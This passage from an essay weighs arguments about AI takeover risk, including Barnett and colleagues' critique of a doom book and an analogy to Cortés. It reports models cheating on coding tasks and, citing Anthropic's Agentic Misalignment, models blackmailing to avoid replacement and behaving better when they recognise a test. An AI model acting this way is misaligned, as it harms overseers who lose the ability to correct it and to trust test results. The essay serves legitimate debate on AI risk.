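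Barnett and two colleagues say the book supports its claim with parables instead of evidence. The chapter on why AIs would have alien motives spends about 800 words on two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 on an invented AI company, and they say it cites almost no research. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems, not proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. An online appendix to the book lists real incidents, including models that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler, but Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is bad in a human way and not at all alien.

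They also compare the book's case for suspecting friendly AIs to the fear that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison everyone. They say this is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is of limited help because we trust the colleague based on a vast number of shared cookies and hardly any poisonings, and we have no such record for AIs that could overpower us.

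*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply by a writer who signs as S.K., disputes the claim that the incidents look human. One version of ChatGPT became obsessed with spirals, which is hard to explain as an ordinary human motive. S.K. adds that human motives would not be very reassuring anyway, since Germans with ordinary human drives embraced Nazism. And no current model could survive without people, so we can infer little about what a more capable one would do from the fact that none has tried to overthrow them. This last argument is sound, but it proves Barnett and colleagues' point about testing, because good behaviour today then cannot count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues have a version of the same problem, because if they expect AIs to behave well both now and later, present behaviour cannot distinguish their theory from the theory that AIs will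 behave well now and revolt later.

The book also argues that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because failure would kill them. Barnett and colleagues answer that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are too powerful to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They say people can find and fix problems during that stage, as they did with cars, planes and electricity. These examples are selected on the outcome, since all three technologies became much safer. A fuller list would include leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades after doctors first warned about it.

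Kokotajlo's model has a middle stage too, and in Mexico the defenders wasted it. The Aztec emperor had months of warning and tried to bribe Cortés to go away. Extra time helps only if people recognise the danger and agree on what to do about it. Unlike the emperor, AI developers can test a system thoroughly before they deploy it.

Those tests now supply some of the direct evidence that Barnett and colleagues asked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios where they faced replacement. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so much more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it identified the scenario as a test, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Results like these are already better evidence about whether AIs would act against people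 than the history of the conquistadors is. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI that tried to take over would find enough human allies to succeed, and historical cases can still help with that question.
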